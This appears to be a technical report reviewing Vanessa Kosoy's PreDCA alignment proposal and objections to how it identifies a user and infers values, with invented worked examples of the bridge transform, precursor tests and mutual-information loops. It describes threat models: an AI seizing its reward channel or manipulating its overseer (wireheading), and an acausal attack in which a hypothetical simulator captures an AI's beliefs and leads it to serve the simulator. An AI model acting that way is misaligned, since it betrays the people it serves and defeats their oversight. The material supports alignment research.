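# Objections to how the PreDCA proposal identifies the user and infers the user's values

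## What PreDCA sets out to define, and the tools it uses

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is a proposal for an AI that works out for itself which person it should serve and what that person wants. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, proposed it in 2022. The designers would give the AI definitions of what counts as an agent, what makes a particular agent the user, and what it means for an agent to value something, rather than a list of human values or a button for signalling approval. The AI would apply these definitions to its best account of the world to identify the user and the user's values, then act on those values.

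PreDCA works only if its definitions are right, and most objections to it describe a world in which those definitions, taken literally, pick out the wrong agent, or the right agent with the wrong values. Following these objections requires some familiarity with infra-Bayesian physicalism, the underlying theory of which computations the universe is running.

### Why define the user at all

In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training an AI to act, the system receives a numerical reward and learns to behave in ways that increase it. The reward reaches the system through some channel, such as a sensor, a keyboard or a file. A sufficiently capable system could take over that channel and set the reward to its maximum, or manipulate the person giving the rewards into giving higher ones. Alignment researchers call this wireheading. Replacing rewards with typed instructions doesn't help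 much, because an AI whose goal is to fulfill whatever instructions it receives has a reason to influence what those instructions are.

PreDCA has no such channel. In Kosoy's view, what the user values is a fact about the world that the AI has to discover, and seizing a keyboard would not change that fact. If the definitions work, persuading or drugging the user would not change it either, because the AI uses the values the user had before it could influence them.

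Rewards are also limited because they depend only on what the AI observes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives the example of an agent that cares how many people suffer from malaria, which it never observes directly. If the designers score this agent on its observations, a convincing false report that people have been cured earns it the same score as curing them.

Kosoy thinks it is easier to point an AI at someone who already has human values than to write those values down by hand, but pointing has difficulties too. Watching a person shows what she did, but not what she would have done in situations that never arose. It is also unclear whether the boundary between the person and her surroundings lies at her muscles, at the nerve cells on the surface of her brain, or somewhere further in. And if engineers attach sensors to her muscles, the AI may end up with a pointer to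 the sensors instead of to her. Kosoy addresses these problems by treating the user as a program. A program has an output for every input, including inputs it never receives, so identifying the right program gives the person's whole policy, meaning her action for every possible history of observations.

The AI should then do better than copy that policy. Kosoy calls this "superimitation", meaning that the AI takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. Her test of success is whether the AI maximizes the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs, where utility is a numerical ranking of outcomes. A person deciding which AI to switch on has only her own beliefs to rely on, and an AI that starts from those beliefs can still end up knowing far more than she does by gathering more evidence.

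One weakness of PreDCA that Kosoy listed in 2022 is that an AI confident it had found its user would defer to that user only as far as the inferred values required. A mistake in the definitions would therefore be serious, because telling the AI to stop might not correct it.

### A world described from no one's viewpoint

Classical theories of ideal agency sharply separate an agent from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and all of the agent's hypotheses are about its own observations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian and list several problems with them.

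A Cartesian agent cannot reason about its own origins, because it has no way to describe a world in which it does not yet exist. That alone would make PreDCA unworkable, since PreDCA requires the user to have existed before the AI. Cartesian agents also take very strange physical hypotheses seriously. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. "All black" is a simple event when described in terms of pixels, so a hypothesis on which a constant of nature changes whenever the camera goes black is barely longer than one on which it stays the same. Described in terms of particles and fields, the same hypothesis is very contrived, because it has to single out one camera in the whole universe.

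The trouble comes from what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules. The laws of physics are not written in terms of pixels, so a Cartesian agent must supplement them with rules for translating the state of the universe into its own observations. These rules are long, and Kosoy and Appel suspect that they take more bits to write down than the laws of physics do.

A hypothesis in their theory describes the world from a bird's-eye view, with no observer in a special position. It covers both physics and computation. For physics, it uses a set Φ of possible histories of the physical universe, from beginning to end. Each hypothesis may describe these in its own terms, such as quantum fields or cells on a grid. For computation, it uses a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most members of Γ are wrong; in one of them, for example, 7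 × 9 equals 42. The theory includes the wrong ones so that it can compare how the world would look under different answers.

A hypothesis is useful because it links its two subjects. Kosoy illustrated this in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, using the example of a computer user who does not yet know what a program will print. The user is uncertain about a piece of mathematics and about which pixels will light up, but she knows that whatever number appears on the screen is the program's output.

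The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of them and doesn't treat any of them as more likely than another. The interview with Filan uses the example of a sequence of bits, one a day, and a hypothesis that describes only the even-numbered days. A Bayesian agent would have to assign probabilities to the odd days too, say fifty-fifty. If those are wrong, Kosoy says, the agent may fail to learn the truth even about the even days. The infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days unspecified and still be guaranteed a minimum expected utility, as long as the true distribution is in its set.

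To choose an action, the agent looks at the worst case. With L for loss (utility with the sign reversed), π for a policy and θ for a distribution that the hypothesis Θ allows under that policy, the agent picks the π that achieves

min over π of ( max over θ of E_θ[L] ).

For example, suppose a hypothesis allows two distributions. A bold policy has an expected loss of 0 under one and 8 under the other, while a cautious policy has an expected loss of 5 under both. A Bayesian who gives the two distributions equal weight computes average losses of 4 and 5 and chooses the bold policy. An infra-Bayesian compares the worst-case losses, 8 and 5, and chooses the cautious policy.

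(Strictly, the members of the set are what Kosoy and Appel call contributions, which are like probability distributions except that the total may fall short of one. This lets the theory strike out possibilities without rescaling the rest.)

The AI does assign probabilities to the many hypotheses it considers. The weight of each hypothesis depends on its description complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Shorter descriptions get more weight, a formal version of Occam's razor. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 article does not explicitly define this weighting, though she does not think defining it would be very difficult.

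### The bridge transform

Given such a hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel use an operation they call the bridge transform to determine which programs the world is running. It relies on a counterfactual test, under which the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

Take a toy case, invented here for illustration. The world contains one robot, and there are two programs of interest, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The robot moves left if P outputs 0 and right if P outputs 1. Nothing depends on Q. The hypothesis leaves both outputs completely open, which gives four computational universes:

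| Output of P | Output of Q | The robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left |
| 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 1 | right |

To test whether the world is running P, we first suppose that P outputs 0 and strike out the rows where it outputs 1. In the rows that remain, the robot goes left. If we instead suppose that P outputs 1, the robot goes right. These two sets of physical possibilities have nothing in common, so the world is running P. When we test Q the same way, the robot may go left or right, depending on P, whether Q outputs 0 or 1. The physical possibilities are identical in both cases, so nothing in the physical world gives a reason to think that Q is running.

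The transform records its result as a set of computational universes, written α, that the physical facts do not distinguish. If the robot goes left, α contains the first two rows of the table. P outputs 0 in both rows, and having the same output throughout α is what it means for P to be running. Q's output differs between the two rows, so Q is not running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later restatement of the theory, shows how little it takes for a computation to count as running. If 7 × 9 is not running, then nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, and nobody has ever laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

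Real cases will be less clear-cut than the robot example. Suppose the robot is unreliable and goes left 90% of the time when P outputs 0 and 30% of the time when P outputs 1. The two distributions now overlap by 0.4, with 0.3 of shared probability on "left" and 0.1 on "right". Kosoy and Appel proved that, for a single program with two possible outputs, the probability that the program is not running is at most this overlap, so P is running with probability at least 0.6.

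The formal definition runs the comparison in reverse. Among all the ways of attaching a set α to the possibilities in the original hypothesis, it allows only those for which replacing the actual outputs with any others in α, while keeping the physics the same, gives a result that is still consistent with the original hypothesis. In the robot's world, when the robot goes left, an α containing all four rows fails because changing P's output to 1 without changing the robot's move produces a combination that the hypothesis forbids. An α containing only the first two rows passes.

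An α containing only the first row also passes the test, because with a single row there is nothing to swap. That single row amounts to the claim that both P and Q are running. The original transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that one isn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that a closer look at the world might always reveal some small-scale feature that depends on Q. This limitation had an awkward consequence for values, the monotonicity principle, under which running an extra computation can never make an outcome worse. The 2025 restatement calls the original transform "liberal" and adds a "conservative" one, built from the largest sets α that pass the test. For the robot, the conservative transform would start from the two-row set and could report that Q is not running.

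The transform depends on the hypothesis leaving the programs' outputs open. If the hypothesis had fixed both outputs at 0 from the start, any swap would have produced a forbidden combination, only single-row sets would have passed, and the transform would have classified every program as running. Kosoy gives this as the reason ordinary probability theory is inadequate for this purpose. Asking whether the world is running a program is meaningful only if one is uncertain about the program's output, without assigning probabilities to it.

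An AI can use the same operation to find itself, without a separate bridge rule. It knows its own source code, which takes a history of observations as input and outputs an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the AI compares the world in which its code outputs "raise the left arm" when given a red room as input with the world in which it outputs "raise the right arm". If the physics differs between the two, then under that hypothesis the universe is running the AI's code with a red room as input, which means the AI sees a red room.

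Most running programs are not agents, so PreDCA needs a further test to identify those that are. Kosoy gives a program a higher score when fewer alternative policies would serve some utility function as well as the program's own policy does, and lowers the score for more complex utility functions. A program with a high score counts as an agent, and the utility function that produces this score is the best guess at what the agent wants.

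### Simulation hypotheses and acausal attack

An AI that weighs hypotheses by simplicity will come across simulation hypotheses, in which all its observations come from a computer that another agent runs. These hypotheses are a practical worry because an agent with goals of its own might exploit them.

In an acausal attack, simulation hypotheses that favour the supposed simulator capture an AI's beliefs. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with two superintelligences, Kappa and Mu. Kappa is a Cartesian AI that somebody deploys in our world. Mu is in a different, purely hypothetical universe and wants to affect ours. The two universes have no physical contact, but Mu can simulate Kappa's surroundings. Kappa cannot tell at the outset whether it is in our universe or in one of Mu's simulations, so it has to give the second possibility some weight. At a moment Mu chooses, the simulation departs from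 what would happen in our world, so that an AI inside it does best by taking some irreversible step in Mu's favour. If Kappa has come to believe that it is in the simulation, it takes that step in our world.

The attack is possible because the AI prefers simple hypotheses. For a Cartesian AI, the true hypothesis consists of the laws of physics plus the long bridge rules that locate one computer in a vast universe. Mu can design the contents of its own universe so that the simulated observations are easy to locate, which gives the false hypothesis the shorter description. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so one that is 20 bits shorter than its rival starts out about a million times as probable. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the moment Mu has picked, so the AI gets no evidence against the false one until it is too late.

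This can go wrong even if Mu does not exist, as long as Kappa can predict Mu's aims in some detail by reasoning about what sorts of agents might run simulations and why. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the complexity penalty for bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel expect this to eliminate the overwhelming advantage of hostile hypotheses, but not the hypotheses themselves.

Under the simulation hypothesis, Mu set up the computer that runs the AI and could have chosen not to. PreDCA has the AI look for the agent responsible for its existence, so the AI may find Mu. It would then infer and serve Mu's values while applying every definition correctly. Kosoy herself raised a version of this problem in 2022, when she noted that a cleverly arranged simulation hypothesis might make a malign agent the user.

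### The protocol

In its original form PreDCA puts these tools together as follows. The AI does the first three steps separately for each hypothesis it entertains.

1. **Detect precursors.** The bridge transform gives the running programs and the agency score picks out the agents among them. A precursor is an agent that, by acting differently, could have kept the AI from existing. The engineer who pressed the start button is one. So, on the face of it, is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any aliens who might have invaded long ago.
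2. **Classify them.** The AI sorts the precursors into benign (humans), irrelevant (animals, earlier AIs) and malign (anything that looks like a hostile simulator). Kosoy suggested that the agents' intelligence and computing resources would help to separate them, along with a rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience.
3. **Discard suspect hypotheses.** If a hypothesis contains a malign precursor, the AI drops the entire hypothesis, on the assumption that it is probably an attack.
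4. **Infer utility functions.** For the human precursors in the hypotheses that survive, the AI works out what each was trying to achieve and combines the results. Kosoy left the method of combination open. One option was to put the utility functions on a common scale and merge them. Another was a vote in which each hypothesis has a say in proportion to its weight.
5. **Act.** The AI follows the policy that does best by the combined values.

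At the time, Kosoy worried that the definition of a precursor, used in the first step, might have major conceptual holes. For the second step, she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, and thought it would take knowledge from outside computer science.

"The human precursors" could include a great many people, most of them dead, and Kosoy soon added a way to single out one user, the agent in the tightest causal loop with the AI. This agent can see everything the AI outputs, and the AI can see much of the agent's behaviour. By 2023, identifying a single user had become central to the proposal. In the specification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI identifies all the agents in each hypothesis, then identifies the user, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. It infers that user's utility function and chooses the policy with the highest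 expected utility across hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user. This version drops the sorting into benign and malign. Kosoy adds an optional refinement in which the possible users, each with their own beliefs and values, bargain with each other and fall back on the policy from the simpler procedure if they fail to agree.

PreDCA specifies what the AI should optimize but not how. Kosoy hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate the result without going through every possible hypothesis one by one, but says that the algorithm's details are unknown.

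### Names and status

The proposal was called PreDCA in 2022. Kosoy renamed it Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) in 2023, and a later note in the same article changes the name to Computational Superimitation (COSI). Infra-Bayesian physicalism is now called Formal Computational Realism. The renamed versions keep parts of PreDCA, and many of the objections raised against it are also relevant to them.

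Under any of these names, it remains an informal specification, not a working system. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the model was inspired by mathematical ideas but not yet rigorous. She expected a rigorous toy version with unrealistic assumptions to come next, and only then a version one could conceivably build. The underlying theory is more developed. Kosoy and Appel proved several results about the bridge transform for finite sets, including that applying it a second time adds nothing new. They had no theorem showing that an agent built on the theory would learn well, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest hole. Kosoy has since said that she hopes to see a superintelligent AI built on COSI or some descendant of it, once the theory is far more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions on paper and in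 scaled-down models. She added that she would not wait for stronger validation if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

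## First definition of the user: an agent that could have prevented the AI

PreDCA needs some fact about the world that ties the AI to the people who built it. In 2022, Kosoy chose the fact that those people could have decided not to build it. In the definition, G is the AI and H is another agent that exists according to a hypothesis Θ. H is a precursor of G under Θ if there is some policy σ for H such that imposing the counterfactual "H follows σ" on Θ leads to G's source code not running.

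An agent H is a precursor if at least one policy σ would have led to the AI not running, however unlikely H was to follow it. "Not running" means the same thing here as in the bridge transform. The AI applies this test separately under each hypothesis, so an engineer can be a precursor under one hypothesis and not exist at all under another. Kosoy left some complications for later, such as an agent that exists only with a certain probability.

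### The creator the definition misses

In the usual infra-Bayesian sense, imposing a counterfactual means keeping the possibilities in which H acts as σ dictates and striking out the rest. Take an engineer who can press a start button or leave it alone (an example invented here, along with its numbers). If she presses it, the AI's code outputs 0 or 1 and a screen shows the result. If she doesn't, the screen stays dark. A hypothesis that leaves both her choice and the code's output open allows four combinations:

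| The engineer | Output of the AI's code | The screen |
|---|---|---|
| presses | 0 | shows 0 |
| presses | 1 | shows 1 |
| doesn't press | 0 | dark |
| doesn't press | 1 | dark |

If we impose "the engineer doesn't press", only the last two rows remain. The screen is dark in both, whatever the code outputs, so the code isn't running. That makes the engineer a precursor, and the definition works so far.

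Now suppose the hypothesis already includes the fact that the engineer presses the button. It allows only the first two rows, and imposing "doesn't press" rules out both. One reader asked Kosoy why this was a problem, since intuitively the AI's code wouldn't run if its creator had decided not to create it. Kosoy answered that the counterfactual contradicts the hypothesis, which leaves an inconsistent hypothesis with no probability, and that it wasn't clear what to do with the result. No world remains in which to check whether the code runs, so a hypothesis under which the engineer certainly created the AI fails to identify her as a precursor.

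The same goes for anyone who merely refrained from interfering, if the hypothesis fixes that they refrained. The definition can perversely count the engineer's cat as a precursor but not the engineer, if the hypothesis fixes that she presses the button but leaves open whether the cat chews through the power cable.

Kosoy tentatively calls this way of imposing a policy "hard counterfactuals". They make sense only for matters on which the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty, meaning that it leaves them open without assigning probabilities. An agent deciding what to do next can safely treat its own future action as open in this sense, but it can't assume this about whether somebody else pressed a button last Tuesday, because a good hypothesis may well determine that.

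### Complexity, worst cases and creation that depends on the AI

Kosoy sketched several possible answers. One is that the troublesome hypotheses may be too complex to matter. In the example, the committed hypothesis is the open one plus an extra clause stating that the engineer presses. If that clause takes ten bits, the committed hypothesis gets about a thousandth of the open one's weight, so it matters little if the AI is wrong about it.

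Whether this works depends on how many bits the clause takes. A general rule that engineers start the machines they build would cover this case in few bits, and a hypothesis might include such a rule anyway because it explains many other things.

Kosoy noticed that the open hypothesis also has a problem. The AI judges a policy by its worst case under each hypothesis. Suppose a dark screen is worth 0, an AI that works badly is worth 3 and one that works well is worth 10. If the engineer's choice is completely open, the worst case is that she never starts the AI, which is worth 0 whichever policy the AI would have followed. The hypothesis therefore has no effect on which policy the AI chooses. Kosoy described such a hypothesis as liable to be "effectively falsified". This is awkward for the button case, because a hypothesis that instead settles whether the engineer presses the button keeps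 the AI from identifying her as the user.

There may be a middle way if the creation of the AI depends on how the AI would behave. Kosoy compared this to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one. Similarly, the engineer might press the button only if she expects the AI to work well. A good policy then has a worst case of 10, compared with 0 for a bad one, so the hypothesis affects what the AI should do. The hypothesis also allows for her not pressing the button, which the counterfactual requires. Kosoy thought this kind of dependence plausible and said detection would work where it holds.

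It may not work in every such case, though. The following difficulty is an inference from the bridge transform that Kosoy didn't discuss. If the engineer learns how the AI would behave by testing its code or working out its outputs on paper, the physical world already depends on those outputs before she decides whether to press the button. By the transform's standard, the code is already running, at least on the inputs she tried, and deciding not to press the button doesn't change that. The definition would have to distinguish a program running in a test from the same program running as the finished AI.

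### Soft counterfactuals

Kosoy's other remedy is to loosen the hypothesis before imposing the policy. A coarsening of Θ is a hypothesis that allows everything Θ allows and possibly more. She first proposed that the AI examine Θ together with those coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe, in the hope that at least one of them would leave the AI's creation open. She later gave a neater version of these "soft counterfactuals":

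1. Take all the coarsenings of Θ, each with the weight that its simplicity earns.
2. Impose "H follows σ" on the whole collection.
3. Rescale what is left so that the total is one again.

In the button case, the four-row table is a coarsening of the hypothesis that the engineer presses. Suppose the table is three bits shorter than that hypothesis, which gives it eight times the weight, and ignore all other coarsenings. The hypothesis that she presses then has 1/9 of the weight and the table has 8/9. Imposing "doesn't press" eliminates that hypothesis and leaves only the table's two dark-screen rows, which have all the weight after rescaling. The AI's code isn't running in either row, so the engineer is a precursor again, even though she was certain to press under the original hypothesis.

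The calculation gives the right answer partly because it includes only one coarsening, and a convenient one. Others drop constraints that the calculation needs. For example, one leaves the engineer's choice open but also drops the wiring between the button and the AI, so the AI may start whether or not she presses the button. The most extreme coarsening is the hypothesis that anything can happen. It is a coarsening of every hypothesis and is very short, so it should get a lot of weight.

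It isn't obvious what the definition should do with these. Suppose a precursor only has to make it *possible* that the AI's code doesn't run. On the anything-can-happen hypothesis that is possible whatever anyone does, so a stranger in another galaxy would qualify as easily as the engineer. Suppose instead that the code must *certainly* not run. Then the same hypothesis disqualifies the engineer, because it allows the AI to start without her. The stricter reading also fits badly with the original bridge transform, which can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. A natural repair would be to compare how far the AI's existence depends on H's policy and set a threshold, but Kosoy's outline has neither the comparison nor the threshold. (These problems with coarsenings are also inferences from her outline.)

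Kosoy also sketched a definition of causation that doesn't impose a policy on anyone. The AI would apply the bridge transform once to find which programs are running, keep only the part of the answer that concerns a chosen set of programs, and apply the transform again to find which programs affect that part. If the chosen set is just the AI's own code, the result should list everything that affects whether the AI runs. She found this definition more elegant but was unsure which of two versions of the middle step was correct.

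The second application doesn't obviously solve the case of the engineer who is certain to press. As in the robot example, the transform treats a program as running when the hypothesis fixes its output in advance. The second application would therefore list the engineer as a cause of the AI, but it would also list any other program with a fixed output, such as one that multiplies 7 by 9.

### Too many precursors

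Even where the counterfactuals work as intended, the definition includes many agents that no one would call the AI's creators. Besides cats and aliens, it covers many dead people, who could have prevented the AI by, for instance, killing one of the engineer's ancestors. Kosoy herself described the problem as assisting "any human that ever lived (and maybe some hominids)".

The definition is this broad because it requires only that H had the power to prevent the AI. H need not have heard of the AI, wanted it to exist, had any reason to act differently or known how to prevent it. Any policy available to H that would have prevented the AI counts, even if H would never really have followed it. For example, a medieval farmer could have written, by what would look like sheer luck, a warning to the engineer's great-grandparents that kept them from ever meeting.

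In the first version of PreDCA, the wishes of every human in this group go into the mixture. The precursor test doesn't give the engineer's wishes more weight than the farmer's. Kosoy responded by picking out one user based on how closely that person and the AI affect each other.

The definition excludes agents that the AI itself creates. Suppose the AI's policy determines whether it builds a robot. Before testing whether the robot is a precursor, the AI has to establish that the robot's program is running. It does this without assuming anything about its own policy, so the hypothesis still allows worlds in which the AI never builds the robot. In those worlds nothing depends on the robot's program. The bridge transform therefore can't establish that the program is running, and the AI never applies the precursor test to the robot.

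Whether an agent is a precursor doesn't depend on dates. A robot might be able to shut the AI down the day after the AI builds it, but it still isn't a precursor, because its existence depends on what the AI does. Kosoy kept precursor detection even after she had a separate way of choosing the user, because without it the AI could create a new agent with convenient wishes and make that agent the nominal user.

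### Sorting the precursors

Because there are so many precursors, possibly including a hostile simulator, PreDCA depends heavily on the classifier that labels them benign, irrelevant or malign. According to Kosoy, the classifier should label humans benign, and it should label non-human agents that really are in the AI's causal past, such as the cat, irrelevant. It should also label at least one precursor malign in most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability.

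A wrong label can do a lot of damage. If the classifier labels the cat malign, the AI rejects every hypothesis that contains the cat, including the true one. If the classifier labels a hostile simulator benign, the AI includes the simulator's wishes among those it tries to serve. If it labels the simulator irrelevant, the AI keeps the hypothesis and continues planning for a world that may not exist.

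Kosoy also wanted the filter to guard against a more physical kind of attack. The AI may run programs on an outside computer to help it think, and one of those programs might hack the system. If the AI would run such a program only because of a malign hypothesis, discarding that hypothesis early prevents the program from running.

A cat would score low on the measures of intelligence and computing resources, a superintelligent simulator would score very high, and humans would fall somewhere in between. Kosoy hoped to supplement these measures and the rough model of humans with whatever people knew by then about other AIs.

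Aliens are a hard case for this scheme. In Kosoy's outline, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. An alien civilization that could have invaded Earth but didn't would be such a precursor. If one exists, an AI that followed the outline literally would discard the true hypothesis. The requirements for the classifier handle this case better, since they class real non-human agents in the AI's past as "irrelevant". But the AI doesn't know in advance which hypothesis is real, and a simulator would also look like an advanced civilization with enormous computers. None of the features Kosoy listed obviously separates aliens from simulators, and by her own account she had no concrete plan for the classifier.

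### Imitation humans, and the end of the classifier

Martín Soto, who published a summary and then a critique of PreDCA in 2022, doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. The attackers in simulation hypotheses can be of any kind that the AI's search for hypotheses turns up, including some very similar to humans. Soto thought the model would have to be very precise to exclude the closest imitations.

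Soto argued that PreDCA can't tell humans from imitations by checking for physical features such as nerve cells, which a simulator may lack. Each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms, and nobody has a general method for finding "nerve cell" in an arbitrary description of physics. Alignment researchers call this the problem of ontology identification. The classifier would have to work from the computations an agent performs instead. Soto added that even if someone could write a physical test, it would be another imperfect proxy that an attacker could satisfy without being human.

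Soto presented this as an intuition, and how much it matters depends on how much weight the hostile hypotheses have before filtering. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier removes 99.9% of that weight. If hostile hypotheses start out a million times as probable as the true one, they are still a thousand times as probable after filtering, so the classifier has achieved very little. If they start out only as probable as the true one, they end up about a thousandth as probable. A rough filter could therefore be worth having if infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the large initial advantage of hostile hypotheses, as Kosoy and Appel expect. Soto's broader worry was that PreDCA, like many other alignment proposals, would still depend on approximate methods for weeding bad candidates out of an enormous search.

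Kosoy replied in November 2022 that she no longer believed a model of human cognition or this sort of pruning was necessary. When she first proposed choosing the user by causal closeness, she had thought the AI would probably still need to detect malign agents. By November she was relying on a conjecture that an AI and a user who can each see what the other sees will reach compatible beliefs, which would prevent hostile hypotheses from misleading the AI about who its user is. She granted that the AI would still discard hypotheses without exactly one user, though it wouldn't need to recognize a human mind to do so.

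Soto's point about imitations therefore no longer applies in its original form, though the protection that replaced the classifier depends on a theorem nobody had proved. The missing engineer is also still a problem, because as long as the user has to be a precursor, an engineer whom the hard counterfactual misses can't be chosen as the user, however closely she interacts with the AI.

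## Second definition: the agent in the closest causal loop with the AI

The medieval farmer and the cat pass the precursor test along with the engineer. To narrow the group down to one, Kosoy also required the user to be the precursor in the tightest causal loop with the AI, meaning that the AI's actions reach this agent, and this agent's actions reach the AI, quickly and with little of their effect lost. The engineer at the terminal meets this requirement, but the farmer doesn't, because he died centuries before the AI displayed anything.

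### Measuring influence with random actions

To find out whether one agent affects another, the AI considers a counterfactual in which the first agent acts at random for part of its timeline. It then works out how much the second agent's observations would reveal about those actions.

The randomness matters because two agents can behave alike without affecting each other. If the AI displays tomorrow's weather, its display will match the forecast a stranger hears on the radio. The match disappears if coin flips determine what the AI displays. Random actions also let an observer learn something by reading the display, which she couldn't do if she already knew what it would show.

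Kosoy measures the influence by mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory. For actions X and observations Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, the uncertainty about eight fair coin flips is 8 bits. Mutual information is zero if the observations and actions are independent, and it can't exceed H(X).

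In an example invented for this report, the AI displays 8 random bits, so there are 256 equally likely messages. A person at the screen sees all 8 bits within a second. This leaves her with no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 8 − 0 = 8 bits. Someone next door hears a chime that sounds only if the first bit is 1. That rules out half of the messages and leaves 128, or 7 bits of uncertainty, so the listener has learned 1 bit. (A listener who misheard one time in ten would learn only about 0.53 bits.) An hour later, a colleague reads all 8 bits in a log.

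The colleague ends up learning as much as the person at the screen, so the amount of information alone can't distinguish them. Kosoy's method must also account for time.

### Future and past cones

In relativity, the future light cone of an event contains everything a light signal from the event could reach. Kosoy uses similar cones, with information in place of light. The future cone of the AI's origin contains the points on other agents' timelines that the AI's actions can affect. The past cone of a later moment t on the AI's timeline contains the points from which other agents can affect what the AI has observed by t.

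An agent meets the intersection of the two cones if the AI can affect it and it can then affect the AI by time t. The farther the agent is from the AI, the larger t must be, and some distant agents never meet the intersection. As a first approximation, Kosoy identifies the user as the precursor who meets it at the smallest t.

To apply this to the example, we also need the return direction. Let each of the three people respond at random, and measure how much the AI's observations reveal about the responses:

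| Person | Learns about the AI's message | AI learns about her response | Loop closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 8 bits, within 1 second | 5 bits | 8 seconds |
| Next door | 1 bit, within 1 second | 1 bit | 5 seconds |
| Reading the log | 8 bits, after 1 hour | 8 bits | 1 hour 10 minutes |

The neighbour closes her loop first, by thumping on the wall or staying quiet. If one bit in each direction counts as influence, the AI takes her for the user. If the minimum is two bits, her loop doesn't count and the person at the screen comes first. So the cones depend on how much information counts as influence, and Kosoy's outline doesn't give a minimum.

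The way the theory handles uncertainty leaves two further gaps, which Kosoy doesn't discuss in this context. First, mutual information is a property of a single probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may allow many. If a hypothesis leaves open whether the screen works, the person in front of it learns 8 bits under one distribution and nothing under another. The definition would need a rule for whether to use the lowest figure, the highest or something else. Second, the counterfactual in which she responds at random has the same problem as the precursor test if the hypothesis already determines how she responds.

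### Sensors that miss most of what the user does

Kosoy noticed that the two directions of the loop differ. The user can see every symbol on the display, so her observations should carry nearly all the information in the AI's actions. But if her actions include every nerve signal leaving her brain, the AI's sensors will miss most of them. Requiring near-complete information in both directions might therefore rule out every candidate, including the user, while requiring very little would let the neighbour qualify.

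Kosoy's answer is to fix t and look for the agent who is still in the intersection at the highest information threshold, instead of fixing the threshold and looking for the earliest t. The designers set t at a value by which they expect only the user to have closed the loop. On the natural reading, an agent's score is the smaller of its two figures, since it has to pass the threshold in both directions. In the example, the person at the screen scores 5, the neighbour 1 and the colleague 8. With t fixed at ten seconds, the colleague is excluded because they haven't yet read the log, so the AI selects the person at the screen. The AI can therefore identify the user from poor information about the user's nerves, as long as its information about everyone else is poorer.

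With t fixed at two hours, the AI would identify the colleague as its user. The right value of t depends on the room, the wiring and people's habits, none of which the mathematics specifies. That seems tolerable, because designers usually know who will be sitting in front of their machine. But the AI then identifies its user partly by a number chosen to suit one physical arrangement, and must apply that number under every hypothesis, including those in which the arrangement is quite different.

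### Causation between programs

Kosoy's alternative definition of causation, which she found more elegant, needs no random actions and applies the bridge transform twice. It is easiest to follow in a small example, again invented for this report.

The AI's code G outputs 0 or 1, and the screen shows the result. The user is also a program, U, which takes what she sees as its input. U(0) computes what she does when she sees a 0, and U(1) computes what she does when she sees a 1. As noted in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, giving a program an input is a special case of running a computation. "She sees a 0" means that the world is running U(0). So the AI affects what she sees exactly when G's output affects which of these computations the world runs.

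The procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the bridge transform to the hypothesis, to find which programs are running in each possible case. If G outputs 0, the user's behaviour depends on U(0). If G outputs 1, it depends on U(1).
2. Choose the programs of interest, here just U(0), and throw away everything except the facts about whether they are running and with what output. These facts now play the part of the physical world.
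3. Apply the bridge transform again. It compares this reduced world under different outputs of G. U(0) runs in one case and not in the other, so G is a cause of U(0) running.

Kosoy mentions one check on the idea. If the programs of interest are all programs, the procedure should return everything that is running, and it does, by a theorem Kosoy and Appel had already proved about repeated use of the transform.

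She was unsure about the second step because there are two ways to throw the rest away. They give different results when the physical world reveals something about two programs jointly. Suppose a light comes on only if programs P and Q give the same output, and both output 0. The lit light leaves two possibilities, both 0 or both 1. If we drop P from each, Q's output could be 0 or 1, so Q doesn't seem to be running. If we instead hold P at its actual output of 0, the light shows that Q's output is also 0, so Q counts as running. The second way follows a construction that Kosoy and Appel proved gives at least as much information as ignoring P altogether or treating P's output as one more physical fact. But more information isn't obviously better here, because it makes more programs count as running and may therefore change which ones count as causes.

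The worked case also has a difficulty, inferred here from the definitions rather than raised by Kosoy. The third step needs the first application to rule out that U(0) is running when G outputs 1. The original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so U(0) may be running whatever G outputs, and the second application can't establish that G makes a difference. The conservative transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* doesn't have this limitation and gives the expected answer in this small case. Kosoy sketched the double transform in 2022, three years before that article, so the sketch would at least need restating with the newer transform.

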